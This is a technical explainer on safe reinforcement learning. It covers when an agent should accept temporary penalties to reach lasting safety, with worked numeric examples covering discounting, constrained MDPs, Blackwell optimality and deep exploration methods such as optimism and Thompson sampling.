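# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when safe behaviour requires temporary penalties

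## The problem, with a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using numbers that score its actions. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep the program from doing damage, both while it learns and afterwards. Designers often attach a penalty, which is a negative number, to whatever the program should avoid. In some tasks, though, the program has to accept temporary penalties to reach lasting safety. For example, a warehouse robot may have to cross a patch of rough floor, and be penalised for it, to get out of a corridor where forklifts pass. If it has learned to turn back at every penalty, it will stay in the corridor, where a forklift could hit it.

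The penalties come before the benefit, so a learner can easily give up too soon. There is usually also an alternative with no initial penalty. It may be safe but give somewhat low rewards, or it may give high rewards but carry a danger that rarely appears.

### Agent, reward and return

The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is what it acts on. At each step the agent is in some *state* (for a robot, perhaps its position, speed and battery charge). It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to a new state. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, which gives either one action for each state or a set of probabilities over several. A *run*, which most papers call an episode, is the sequence of steps from a starting state to an end, if there is one. A penalty is a negative part of the reward.

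The action with the highest immediate reward can be the wrong one. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves users on the ground while its battery runs low. If it stays above a dense cluster of users, it earns a high reward now but may soon lose power and fail its mission. Flying to a charging station earns less now but may earn more over the whole mission.

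For this reason the agent's target is the *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, in which later rewards weigh less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and gives earlier rewards more weight. With γ at 0, the agent considers only the next reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step. With γ at 0.95, that chance is one in twenty, so the agent plans as if the run will last roughly twenty steps, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second.

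The *value function* gives the expected return from a state, or from an action taken in a state, under a given policy. An agent usually starts without these values and has to estimate them from experience. A *critic* is a learned estimate of this kind, for either future reward or future harm.

Estimating values requires *exploration*, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. One common method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one.

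### The junction

A robot stands at a junction and chooses once. After that the route runs its course.

One way is a *penalised route*, a course of action that incurs penalties for a limited time and then reaches lasting safety. Here it has four steps, each with a penalty of 1 and no reward, and leads to a safe area that gives a reward of 1 per step forever.

The other way is a *penalty-free route*, a competing course of action that incurs no penalty at first, whether or not it is safe in the long run. It has two versions. Version A is safe and gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. Version B gives a reward of 1 per step, but each step has a 1% chance of a failure that subtracts 50 from the reward and ends the run.

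With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

- **Penalised route:** the four penalties add up to 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.8574, or about 3.71. The safe area is worth 20 on arrival, which four steps of delay shrink to 0.8145 × 20, or about 16.29. The difference is about 12.6.
- **Version A:** half of 20, so 10.
- **Version B:** call its value V. Each step brings 1, less 1% of 50, and with a chance of 99% the run goes on. So V = 1 − 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.95 × V, which gives 0.5/0.0595, or about 8.4. (This counts the step's ordinary reward even when the failure happens on that step.)

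The penalised route is therefore the best of the three, and B is the worst. The expected loss from failure is 0.5 a step, which leaves B with a net reward of 0.5 a step, the same as A. B's total is lower, at 8.4 compared with 10 for A, only because a failure also ends the run, so the agent loses all later reward.

The penalised route also shows that value can rise while reward is negative. The robot receives a reward of −1 at each step, but its value rises from 12.6 at the junction to 14.3, 16.1 and 18.0 after the first three steps, and to 20 on arrival in the safe area.

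All of this assumes that somebody knows the numbers. A learner has only what it has tried. Suppose it has walked each route for four steps, has not seen B fail, and assumes that things will go on as they have so far:

| Route | True value | Value if the first four steps went on for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised route | 12.6 | −20 |
| Penalty-free, version A | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty-free, version B | 8.4 | 20 |

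The order in the last column is the reverse of the true one. A single longer trial corrects the error on the penalised route, because the safe area always begins at the fifth step. The error on B is harder to correct, because a trial of 100 steps still has a 37% chance of passing without a failure (0.99 to the power of 100). After such a trial, the learner's record of B is correct, but its estimate for B is still 20. A learner that knows the penalised route perfectly but has not yet seen B fail compares 12.6 with 20 and takes the worse route.

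The ranking also depends on the discount factor, since A is better than the penalised route if the discount factor is low enough. A is better than B at any discount factor above 0.

### A penalty in the reward, or a separate cost

The calculations above put harm and benefit on a single scale. A failure carries a penalty of 50, so fifty steps of ordinary reward offset it, ignoring discounting. This is reasonable for wear on a gearbox, but for an injury to a bystander, many designers would rather set a limit than choose a penalty that reward can offset.

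The standard way to do so is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a formulation that *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to Altman (1999). A Markov decision process is the setting described so far, with states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained form adds a second signal, the *cost* c, and a limit b on its expected total:

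$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

Here π is the policy, and the limit b is the *cost budget*. This formulation is attractive because it provides "a clear separation of reward and safety signals", as *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) puts it. Murphy notes that control theorists use "cost" for what reinforcement learning handles as reward, but in a CMDP, cost and reward are separate quantities.

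The comparison changes when the penalties and the failure count as a cost instead of as part of the junction's rewards. The penalised route now has a return of 16.3 and a cost of 3.7. A has a return of 10 and no cost. B has the highest return by a small margin, at 16.8, but an expected cost of 8.4. If the robot must always take the same route, a cost budget of 5 rules out B and leaves the penalised route as the best choice. A budget of 3 rules out both B and the penalised route, leaving A.

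So a penalty acts as a price and a budget as a ceiling. Under a price, enough later reward can always justify the four bad steps. Under a ceiling that is too low, no later reward can. (Many algorithms work with both: they put a price on cost, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and adjust it during training until the policy meets the budget.)

The four penalised steps add up to 3.7 with discounting and 4 without, so a budget of 3.8 would allow the penalised route only if the penalties are discounted. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many safe-learning tasks set their limit as an undiscounted sum over a run, even where the theory uses discounting, and that the limit and the total must be on the same scale.

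### Two meanings of "temporary"

"Temporary penalty" can mean two things, and methods that help with one may not help with the other.

In the first meaning, the penalty ends within a run. Even after the robot has finished learning and has the best possible policy, it takes four penalised steps each time it starts from the junction. Over a thousand such runs, that makes four thousand penalised steps. Further training can't remove them, because the robot has to take them to reach the safe area.

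In the second meaning, the problem ends when training ends. A *violation* is being in a state, or taking an action, that a safety constraint forbids. Suppose that failures on B are violations and that the learner has ten of them before its estimate of B drops below its estimate of A. From then on it always takes A and never fails again, but training has already broken ten robots.

Either can occur without the other. A robot with an accurate map could compute the value of the penalised route and take it without any trials. It would then incur the four penalties in each run but commit no violations in training. The learner that settled on A is the opposite case. Most real learners face both because they have no map and must go through the penalised steps during training to find the safe area beyond them.

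The CMDP formula covers only the first meaning. It limits the expected cost of a policy π, so a method can exceed the limit many times during the search and still return a policy well within it. Whether those violations are acceptable depends on where the training takes place. In a simulator, breaking ten robots only wastes some computing time.

### Where the question comes from

Control engineers had reason to care about the second meaning early, because they wanted to train on plants that were in production. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wrote *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* from that position. Four of them worked at Siemens, and their test case was a simplified gas turbine. They objected that earlier work on risk either assumed known dynamics or tolerated undesirable states during exploration. Their stricter requirement was that the learner gather its data without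 ever causing a fatal transition, meaning one whose reward falls below a set threshold.

The threshold applies to single steps, unlike a budget on the total. At −1, the value used for the turbine, the junction's penalised route just passes, because each of its four steps scores exactly −1. B does not pass, because a failing step scores −49. A threshold of −0.5 would also forbid the penalised route, whatever lies at the end of it.

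Hans and colleagues also saw that a high current reward does not show that a state is safe. More fuel gives their turbine more power, but above half fuel it also makes a damaging vibration, the "humming", grow from step to step. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 1, their equations give a reward of about 3.6, close to the maximum. But the controller can lower the fuel by only 0.05 a step, and even if it does so at every step, the humming passes 10 on the fifth step and the reward falls to about −2. They called such a state supercritical, meaning that no policy starting from it is guaranteed to avoid a fatal transition. (In later terminology, it lies outside the feasible set, the states from which some policy can avoid violations for ever.) For states that are still recoverable, they proposed a *backup policy*, which takes over and brings the system back to safety.

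The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They grouped it with accidents that happen even though the designer has written down the correct objective, because the system acts on too little data or poor data. The learner that estimates B at 20 is in that position. In their example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try touching a wet mop to an electrical outlet. They wrote that some bad actions can destroy the agent or trap it in states it cannot get out of.

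"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that epsilon-greedy exploration makes no attempt to avoid dangerous actions, and that exploration that follows one coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than random moves. This makes it harder to find long penalised routes safely, since a learner must persist to reach the end of one. Projects with real robots have often relied on hard-coded rules, such as one that overrides a helicopter's policy and makes it climb when it comes too close to the ground. The paper argues that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.

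Hans and colleagues wanted no fatal transitions at all, whereas Amodei and colleagues wanted to keep exploration from having bad or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh its long-term value, which allows some harm if the value is high enough. One approach they sketch is similarly permissive. It uses a trusted policy and a model of the environment, and lets an aircraft dive towards the ground as long as it can pull out in time. Both papers focus mainly on learners that are too bold, but a learner at the junction can also be too careful. The robot that refuses every penalty and settles for A never breaks anything, but it gives up about a fifth of the return it would have earned on the penalised route.

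## When a route with early penalties is the better one

With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalised route at the junction is worth 12.6 and version A is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 3.1 and 5, so the robot should take A.

### The discount threshold

Take a route with a penalty p on each of its first k steps and a reward s on every later step. The alternative gives a reward b on every step from the start. Their values are

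$$V_{\text{penalised}} = \frac{-p\,(1-\gamma^k) + s\,\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{free}} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

Both have the same denominator, so the penalised route is better when

$$\gamma^k > \frac{b+p}{s+p}$$

In version A, k is 4, p and s are 1, and b is 0.5. The right-hand side is therefore 0.75, and its fourth root is about 0.931, so the penalised route is better when the discount factor is above that value. Against version B, the threshold is slightly lower, about 0.922, because a failure on B also ends the run.

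The safe area must give more reward per step, s, than the alternative, b. If s is no larger than b, the right-hand side is at least 1 and no discount factor below 1 satisfies the condition. If s is larger, the threshold for the discount factor rises with a longer crossing, a larger penalty or a smaller advantage in reward. It rises to 0.986 if the crossing takes 20 steps instead of 4, to 0.988 if the penalty is 10 per step instead of 1, and to 0.987 if b is 0.9.

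Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most studies set the discount factor very close to 1, for instance at 0.99. Even at 0.99, an agent with the junction's rewards would accept a crossing of at most 28 steps, which is 2.8 seconds of penalties for a robot that acts ten times a second.

Discounting can also favour the poorer choice when there are no penalties. Schneckenreither describes an agent that repeats either a short loop with an average reward of 1 per step or a longer loop with an average of 2. Below a discount factor of about 0.803, the short loop has the higher discounted value. He adapted the example from Mahadevan, who had put the threshold at 0.75, so these thresholds are easy to get wrong even in a small problem.

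### Runs of limited length

Now drop discounting and let the run last T steps. The penalised route returns (T − k)s − kp and the alternative returns Tb, so the penalised route is better when

$$T > \frac{k\,(s+p)}{s-b}$$

The numerator is the reward lost over the k bad steps compared with already being in the safe area. The denominator is the safe area's advantage per step, so the ratio is the number of steps the penalised route needs to break even. In version A it is 4 × 2 / 0.5 = 16. Both routes return 8 over 16 steps, and the penalised route is ahead from step 17.

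The payback time is also a rough guide to the discount threshold. In version A, 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is 14.4 and the payback time is 16. With a penalty of 50 a step, they are about 406 and 408. So a designer who can estimate the payback time can check whether a discount factor is high enough by seeing whether 1/(1 − γ) is at least about as large as the payback time.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe the common practice of capping each training run at a fixed number of steps, far below the total training budget, so that the agent gets many runs. Suppose the cap is 12 steps and the learner ignores everything after it. The penalised route then returns 4 and A returns 6, so the learner settles on A, which is the better route over 12 steps. If the finished robot then works for 1,000 steps at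 a time, it collects 500 per run instead of the 992 it would collect on the penalised route.

Discounting and a cap on run length are worse together than either is alone. A discount factor of 0.95 is high enough to favour the penalised route in endless runs, but a capped run has to last at least 27 steps before that route has the higher return. So a designer who chooses an adequate discount factor can still train the robot to take the wrong route by setting the cap too low.

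In principle, a learner can avoid the reversal by treating the cap as an interruption and adding its estimate of the value of the last state it reached. This works only if that estimate is good, and a robot that always starts at the junction never receives a reward from the safe area if the cap is four steps or fewer.

If runs really end after a fixed time, the best action depends on how much time is left. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which is optimal only in the final seconds. Similarly, a robot that could leave version A at any moment should leave if it has 17 steps left but stay if it has 16. A policy that receives the robot's position but not the time left can't distinguish these cases.

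### The long-run average

One way to avoid choosing a discount factor or a horizon is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run, which the literature also calls the *gain*:

$$g = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]$$

The penalised route has an average reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for version A and 0 for version B. Version B averages 0 because a failure eventually ends the run and no reward follows.

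This criterion selects the right route at the junction, but it would do so however large the penalties were. The four penalties add up to a fixed sum, so their contribution to the average tends to 0 as the run gets longer. Even a penalty of a million per step would leave the average at 1. As Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, the average return does not depend on what the agent collects in finite time. The criterion therefore favours the penalised route whenever s is larger than b, whether the crossing takes four steps or four thousand.

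It also gives no weight to a failure that happens once. B scores 0 because its rewards stop, and it would still score 0 if the failure subtracted fifty million instead of 50. This is a serious defect for a safety problem, since the worst accidents can often happen only once.

### Telling a short crossing from a long one

Several refinements of the average restore the missing distinctions. The simplest uses the *bias*, which adds up how far each reward falls above or below the long-run average:

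$$h = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (r_t - g)\Big]$$

(If the rewards keep cycling, this sum may not settle, and the definition needs an averaged limit instead.) Suppose three different crossings lead to the same safe area:

| Route | Average | Bias | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, penalty 1 each | 1 | −8 | 12.58 | 92.12 |
| Four steps, penalty 4 on the first and none after | 1 | −8 | 12.29 | 92.06 |
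| Ten steps, penalty 1 each | 1 | −20 | 3.95 | 80.88 |
| Version A, no penalty | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The first route has four penalised steps. Each scores −1, which is 2 below the long-run average of 1, so the route's bias is −8. The ten-step crossing has a bias of −20. A policy is *bias-optimal* if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average. This rules out the ten-step crossing, because its bias is lower than the first route's. It also rules out version A, which has the highest bias in the table, 0, but a lower average.

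The average and the bias are the first two terms in an expansion of the discounted value:

$$V_\gamma = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + h + e(\gamma)$$

The remainder e(γ) shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. For the first route at γ = 0.99, the first two terms give 100 − 8 = 92, and the true value is 92.12. When γ is near 1, the first term is far larger than the others, so the route with the higher average reward is better, and the bias matters only when the averages are equal.

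The first two routes in the table tie on both. They differ in when the penalties fall, and a discounted return slightly favours later ones. *n-discount optimality*, which Veinott introduced in 1969, picks up differences of this kind. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every starting state,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1} \frac{V_\gamma(\pi^*) - V_\gamma(\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^n} \ge 0$$

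The n-discount optimality criterion is the average criterion when n = −1 and bias optimality when n = 0. It divides the difference in value between two policies by (1 − γ)^n and takes the limit as γ approaches 1, so a higher n magnifies small differences more. The first route's advantage over the second is about 6(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1. This vanishes in the limit for n = 0, but for n = 1 dividing by 1 − γ leaves 6, so the first route is better.

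A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it has the highest discounted value for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Such a policy is n-discount optimal for every n. The four-step crossing with even penalties is the Blackwell-optimal route among the four in the table. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore incurs a temporary penalty of any finite size if this leads to a better long-run average, as an average-optimal policy does, but it incurs no more penalty than necessary.

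### How high the discount factor has to be

Blackwell proved in 1962 that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists in every problem with finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the argument. Under a fixed policy, the values of the states solve a set of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either 0 everywhere or 0 at only finitely many discount factors. It is enough to compare policies that fix one action for each state, and there are finitely many of these, so there is a last discount factor at which any two of them swap rank, above which the ranking stays the same.

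At the junction, the penalised route's advantage over A is (2γ⁴ − 1.5)/(1 − γ), which changes sign once, at γ ≈ 0.931. In general, the best policy can change several times as γ rises, though only finitely often, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the better of two policies can change at any even number of chosen discount factors. So raising γ a little doesn't always bring the agent closer to the far-sighted choice.

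They use this to define the *Blackwell discount factor*, the level above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell-optimal. One of their examples has three actions:

- The first gives a reward of 1 and then nothing.
- The second gives 0, then 6, then a penalty of 8.
- The third gives 0, then 8/3, then a penalty of 16/9.

The second action is best for discount factors between 1/4 and 1/2, where the 6 has enough weight in the return but the 8 does not yet. From 1/2 upwards the first action is optimal, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal action. But the third action ties with it at exactly 3/4, so an algorithm run at 3/4 could return the third action, which is not Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, had used the smaller threshold, here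 1/2, which doesn't guarantee a Blackwell-optimal policy.

Nobody can read the Blackwell discount factor off a large problem, but a designer can bound it. The difference between two policies leads to a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that is 0 at the last swap and also at 1. Number theory gives a minimum distance between two distinct roots of such a polynomial. Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain

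$$1 - \gamma_{\text{bw}} > \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}$$

where N is twice the number of states minus 1, and L grows with the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the rewards and probabilities. The junction with version A has six states, which gives N = 11 and L of about 400 million. The formula then guarantees only that the Blackwell discount factor is more than about 10⁻¹⁰³ below 1. Its true value is 0.931.

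Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, found much tighter bounds. Where no transition is random, and with rewards scaled to whole numbers no larger than W, their simplest bound for n states is

$$\gamma_{\text{bw}} \le 1 - \frac{1}{24W\binom{2n}{n}}$$

For the junction, the formula gives about 0.99998, which a computer can represent, but with sixty states instead of six, the gap below 1 is only about 2 × 10⁻³⁷. The paper gives sharper bounds for larger problems but describes the results as still very close to 1.

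This is partly a weakness of the proofs, as the junction shows, but some problems do have thresholds that high. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites hard cases with random transitions in which 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold grows like 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states. With 90 states, that is about a billion. A simpler reason is that the time needed to make up for early penalties grows without limit as b approaches s. If b is 0.999 and s is 1, making up for four penalised steps takes 8,000 steps. This is why every bound of this kind assumes rewards and probabilities of limited precision.

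A system that faces many problems needs a discount factor above the highest of their thresholds. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to a finite set of reasoning problems that each end after a limited number of steps, and proves that a Blackwell-optimal policy is then also optimal without discounting. It is harder to prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists when the objective penalises risk as well as low expected reward. According to *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024), the classical proof doesn't carry over directly, because the values are no longer ratios of polynomials and the best policy may have to change over time.

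### What a high discount factor costs a learner

It might seem safest to set the discount factor as close to 1 as possible. The difficulty is the amount of computation and experience this takes. Gaubert and colleagues report that when the rewards and transitions are known, standard methods need a number of iterations that grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ). When a learner has to discover them by trial, the guarantees for the methods they cite grow as the cube of that number. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the first figure by 5 and the second by 125. These are worst-case guarantees, so a given learner may do much better. (With a known model, linear programming avoids much of the problem, and Grand-Clément and Petrik use it to find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time.)

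Dewanto and Gallagher saw the trade-off when they trained agents on a small grid-navigation task with different discount factors. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The critical discount factor was about 0.83. Lower settings led to worse final policies, and higher ones slowed learning. The best setting was at or just above the critical value, which a designer usually doesn't know.

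Precision is another problem. If the average reward isn't close to 0, the term g/(1 − γ) adds a large amount to every value, so the differences between actions are small by comparison. In Schneckenreither's example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the right action has a value of 100.502 and the wrong one 100.482. A neural network that estimates both to within a tenth of a per cent could easily rank them in the wrong order. He proposes learning the average separately and subtracting it, so that the agent compares actions by the bias and the remainder.

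Dewanto and Gallagher cite a result by Petrik and Scherrer that, when rewards are rare, using a lower discount factor than the true problem requires can improve performance, because it reduces estimation errors by more than it distorts the objective. That argument doesn't help on a penalised route when the discount factor is below the route's threshold. At 0.9, for example, even a learner with perfect estimates chooses version A.

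### Whether discounting should decide a safety question

Many people would object that whether a robot leaves a dangerous corridor should not depend on the choice between a discount factor of 0.92 and one of 0.94. Schneckenreither reports that Mahadevan called discounting "unsafe" because it encourages an agent to prefer short-term gains to long-term benefits. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run a policy forever if it is suboptimal only because somebody specified the wrong criterion.

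The objection doesn't apply to every discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that belongs to the task, such as an interest rate or a chance that somebody switches the robot off, from artificial discounting, which designers add to keep sums finite and algorithms stable. If the robot has a one-in-ten chance of being switched off at each step, it should take version A, because it will probably be switched off before it can benefit from the safe area. But a constant discount factor assumes that this chance is the same everywhere. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant factor can be inaccurate when the end of a run depends on states or actions. The end of a run usually does depend on them in a safety problem.

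The objection seems right where the discounting is artificial, but the designer still has to choose how to treat temporary harm after removing the discount. The average criterion has no discount factor and puts no limit on temporary harm. A separate cost with a budget does limit harm, but somebody has to set the budget and decide how to add up costs over time. If the costs are discounted, the discount factor can still determine which route counts as safe, even though harm is no longer part of the reward. At the junction, B's expected cost without discounting is 50, compared with 4 for the penalised route. With a discount factor of 0.8, B's expected cost is 2.40 and the penalised route's is 2.95, so a budget of 2.5 would allow B and forbid the penalised route. B has the lower expected cost when the discount factor is below about 0.852.

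A lexical ordering, which puts safety first and uses reward only to break ties, raises the same issue. If "safer" means fewer penalised steps, the robot always takes A. If it means a lower chance of ever failing, A and the penalised route tie at zero, and comparing their rewards again requires a discount factor or a horizon. Gaubert and colleagues note that bias and n-discount optimality are themselves lexical orderings. Both give lasting rewards and penalties priority over temporary ones.

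Such orderings are harder to apply to learned estimates, because two estimates are almost never exactly equal and the second criterion would hardly ever be used. Schneckenreither's algorithm therefore treats values within a small tolerance as tied. In a safety-first ordering, the tolerance would be the amount of safety the agent may give up for reward, so the designer would still have to choose a number for the trade-off. Solms (2021), in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, suggests an explicit weight between long-run performance and performance on the way there, and leaves the choice of weight to later research.

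A budget is probably the easiest of these numbers to defend, as long as it applies to undiscounted costs. A safety engineer can judge whether four steps on a rough floor are acceptable, but would have trouble judging whether a discount factor of 0.93 is.

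## Why exploration misses the penalised route

With a high enough discount factor, the penalised route is the best choice for a robot that knows where it leads. A robot that is still learning has to follow the route to find this out, and the usual exploration methods make it turn back before the end.

### Turning back at every step

Suppose the robot can now give up before any of the four penalised steps. Each run starts at the junction. If the robot gives up there, it takes version A, which is worth 10. If it gives up later, it first returns to the junction, which takes one step with no reward or penalty, and then takes A.

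With a discount factor of 0.95, the robot's return is 8.0 if it retreats after one penalised step, 6.6 if it retreats after two, and 5.3 if it retreats after three. It gets 12.6 only if it takes all four. Every incomplete attempt is therefore evidence against the route, and that evidence is stronger the closer the robot gets to the safe area before retreating.

Suppose the robot uses Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration and starts with all its estimates at 0. It tries the first penalised step, receives −1 and lowers its estimate for that step. It then tries A, receives 0.5 and raises its estimate for A. From then on A looks best, and the robot steps onto the rough floor only when it takes a random action. Once there, it prefers to retreat, because retreating leads back to A and it has received only another penalty from the next step. Its estimate for the first step settles at about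 8.0, which is the correct value of taking the step and then retreating, as the robot has always done.

How long it takes to cross by accident depends on how often the robot goes against its own preference. If it chooses between going on and giving up by tossing a coin, it makes four correct choices in a row once in 16 tries. If it already prefers to give up and errs 5% of the time, it crosses once in 20⁴, or 160,000, tries. (With two actions, a 5% error rate corresponds to an epsilon of 10%, since half of the random draws pick the preferred action anyway.)

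The cautious learner also incurs far more penalties. In 160,000 tries, it takes the first penalised step about 8,000 times, the second 400 times, the third 20 times and the fourth once. It therefore takes about 8,400 penalised steps for one crossing, compared with 15 for the coin-tosser and 4 for a robot that keeps going.

Designers could raise the rate of random actions, but the robot would then act at random more often everywhere, including next to the forklifts. *Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) explains why large systems still use epsilon-greedy, the method of taking random actions at a set rate. It is simple, needs no estimate of uncertainty, and limits the disruption from random actions by limiting their rate. But it chooses those actions without using the data, so it often tries options that the data have already shown to be poor.

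### Deep Sea

The standard test for this failure is a small grid world called Deep Sea. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a diver's search for a chest. The grid is N by N. Each run starts in the top left corner and lasts N steps, and every step takes the agent down one row and either left or right. Along the diagonal, each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and a move left carries no penalty. The chest is in the bottom right corner, and the agent opens it by moving right once more from there. It holds either treasure, for a reward of 1, or a bomb, for a reward of −1.

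The agent must move right N times in a row to open the chest, and a single move left puts the chest out of reach for the rest of the episode. If the chest holds treasure, the best policy is to always move right, which gives a return of 0.99. Whether action 1 or action 2 means "right" varies at random from cell to cell, so the agent can't solve the task by learning to repeat one action.

An agent that moves at random opens the chest with probability 2⁻ᴺ, so it needs about 2ᴺ runs on average. That is 16 runs for N = 4, as at the junction, and about a million for N = 20. For N = 50 it is about 10¹⁵, which would take more than 35,000 years at a thousand runs a second. An agent that has learned to avoid the penalties needs even more runs, about ten trillion for N = 10 with a 5% error rate at each cell.

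An agent that heads for what it hasn't yet seen needs at most N runs to learn the whole route. In the first run it doesn't know which action means "right", so it guesses. If it guesses wrong, it still learns the correct action for that cell, and in the next run it moves right there and guesses at the second cell. It learns at least one more cell of the diagonal in each run, and because half of the guesses are correct, it needs (N + 1)/2 runs on average. With N = 50 and every guess wrong, its penalties before it knows the whole route add up to about 0.25, a quarter of the treasure.

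Osband and colleagues compare several rules for exploring, assuming that the agent knows the layout and considers treasure and bomb equally likely:

| Rule | What the agent does in a diagonal cell it already knows | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the best-looking action | Moves left, because the chest is worth 0 on average and moving right carries a penalty | Never learns |
| Take the best-looking action with random departures | Moves right only by accident | About 2ᴺ |
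| Take an action if it pays or teaches something at once | Moves left, because that cell has nothing more to teach | Never learns |
| Assume the best that is still possible | Moves right, because there may be treasure | At most N |
| Draw a plausible guess before each run and follow it | Moves right in about half of the runs | About 2N |

(Their running text gives 2ᴺ for the first and third rules, but their own summary table and the argument itself support "never".)

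The third rule fails even though it rewards gaining information, because it counts only what the agent will learn from the next step, and a known cell on the way to the chest teaches it nothing. Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for exploration that also counts what an action will let the agent learn later. An agent that explores this way may accept a series of losses even if it expects to learn something only at the end, as a penalised route requires. They trace the idea to Kearns and Singh, who showed in 2002 that a learner must plan its exploration over several steps to keep its learning time from exploding as the problem grows.

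### Giving value to the unknown

The simplest way to explore deeply is optimism, where the learner gives each untried action the highest return it could plausibly have. If the robot at the junction knows that no step ever gives more than 1, that return is 20. After one penalised step, the most the route can be worth from the junction is −1 + 0.95 × 20 = 18. After two, three and four such steps, this maximum falls to 16.1, 14.3 and 12.6. All are above A's 10, so the robot would come back and go further even if every run ended after one new step.

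Optimism also limits how long the robot persists. If the penalties continued, its optimistic estimate for the penalised route would be 11.0 after five steps and 9.4 after six. The robot would then take A in every later run. That would be the right choice, because at this discount factor a reward of 1 per step could not make up for six penalties. The stopping point depends on the maximum reward the designer assumes. With a maximum of 2 per step, the robot would persist for up to 13 penalised steps.

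Optimism helps much less with version B. The robot's estimate for B also starts at 20, so it prefers B even to a penalised route it has already crossed, until it has seen enough failures.

In large problems, the highest plausible return is usually too hard to compute. A common substitute is a bonus for rarely tried actions, which shrinks as the learner tries them more. If the learner adds the bonus only when it picks its next action, the bonus for the first penalised step fades after a few tries and the penalty remains. The value of the first step therefore has to include the bonuses of later steps, so that the robot still has a reason to head for the unexplored end of the route.

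Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a rule of this kind, which they take from earlier work by O'Donoghue and colleagues:

$$u(s,a) = \eta(s,a) + \gamma^2 \max_{a'} u(s',a')$$

Here η is the uncertainty about a single step, s′ is the next state, and u is an upper limit on the uncertainty about the whole value. η and u are variances, so the discount factor is squared. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimated value plus β times the standard deviation, √u. The standard deviation due to something unknown k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, as is a reward at that distance. A discount factor that is too low therefore makes the safe area look less valuable and also weakens the robot's reason to explore it.

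The second approach uses a random plausible value instead of the highest one. It extends Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data. Before each run, the agent draws one value function from those that fit its experience and follows it to the end of the run. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025) point out in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* that as long as part of the problem is unexplored, infinitely many value functions generally fit the data. These functions differ only where the agent hasn't been, so some predict a reward at the end of the penalised route.

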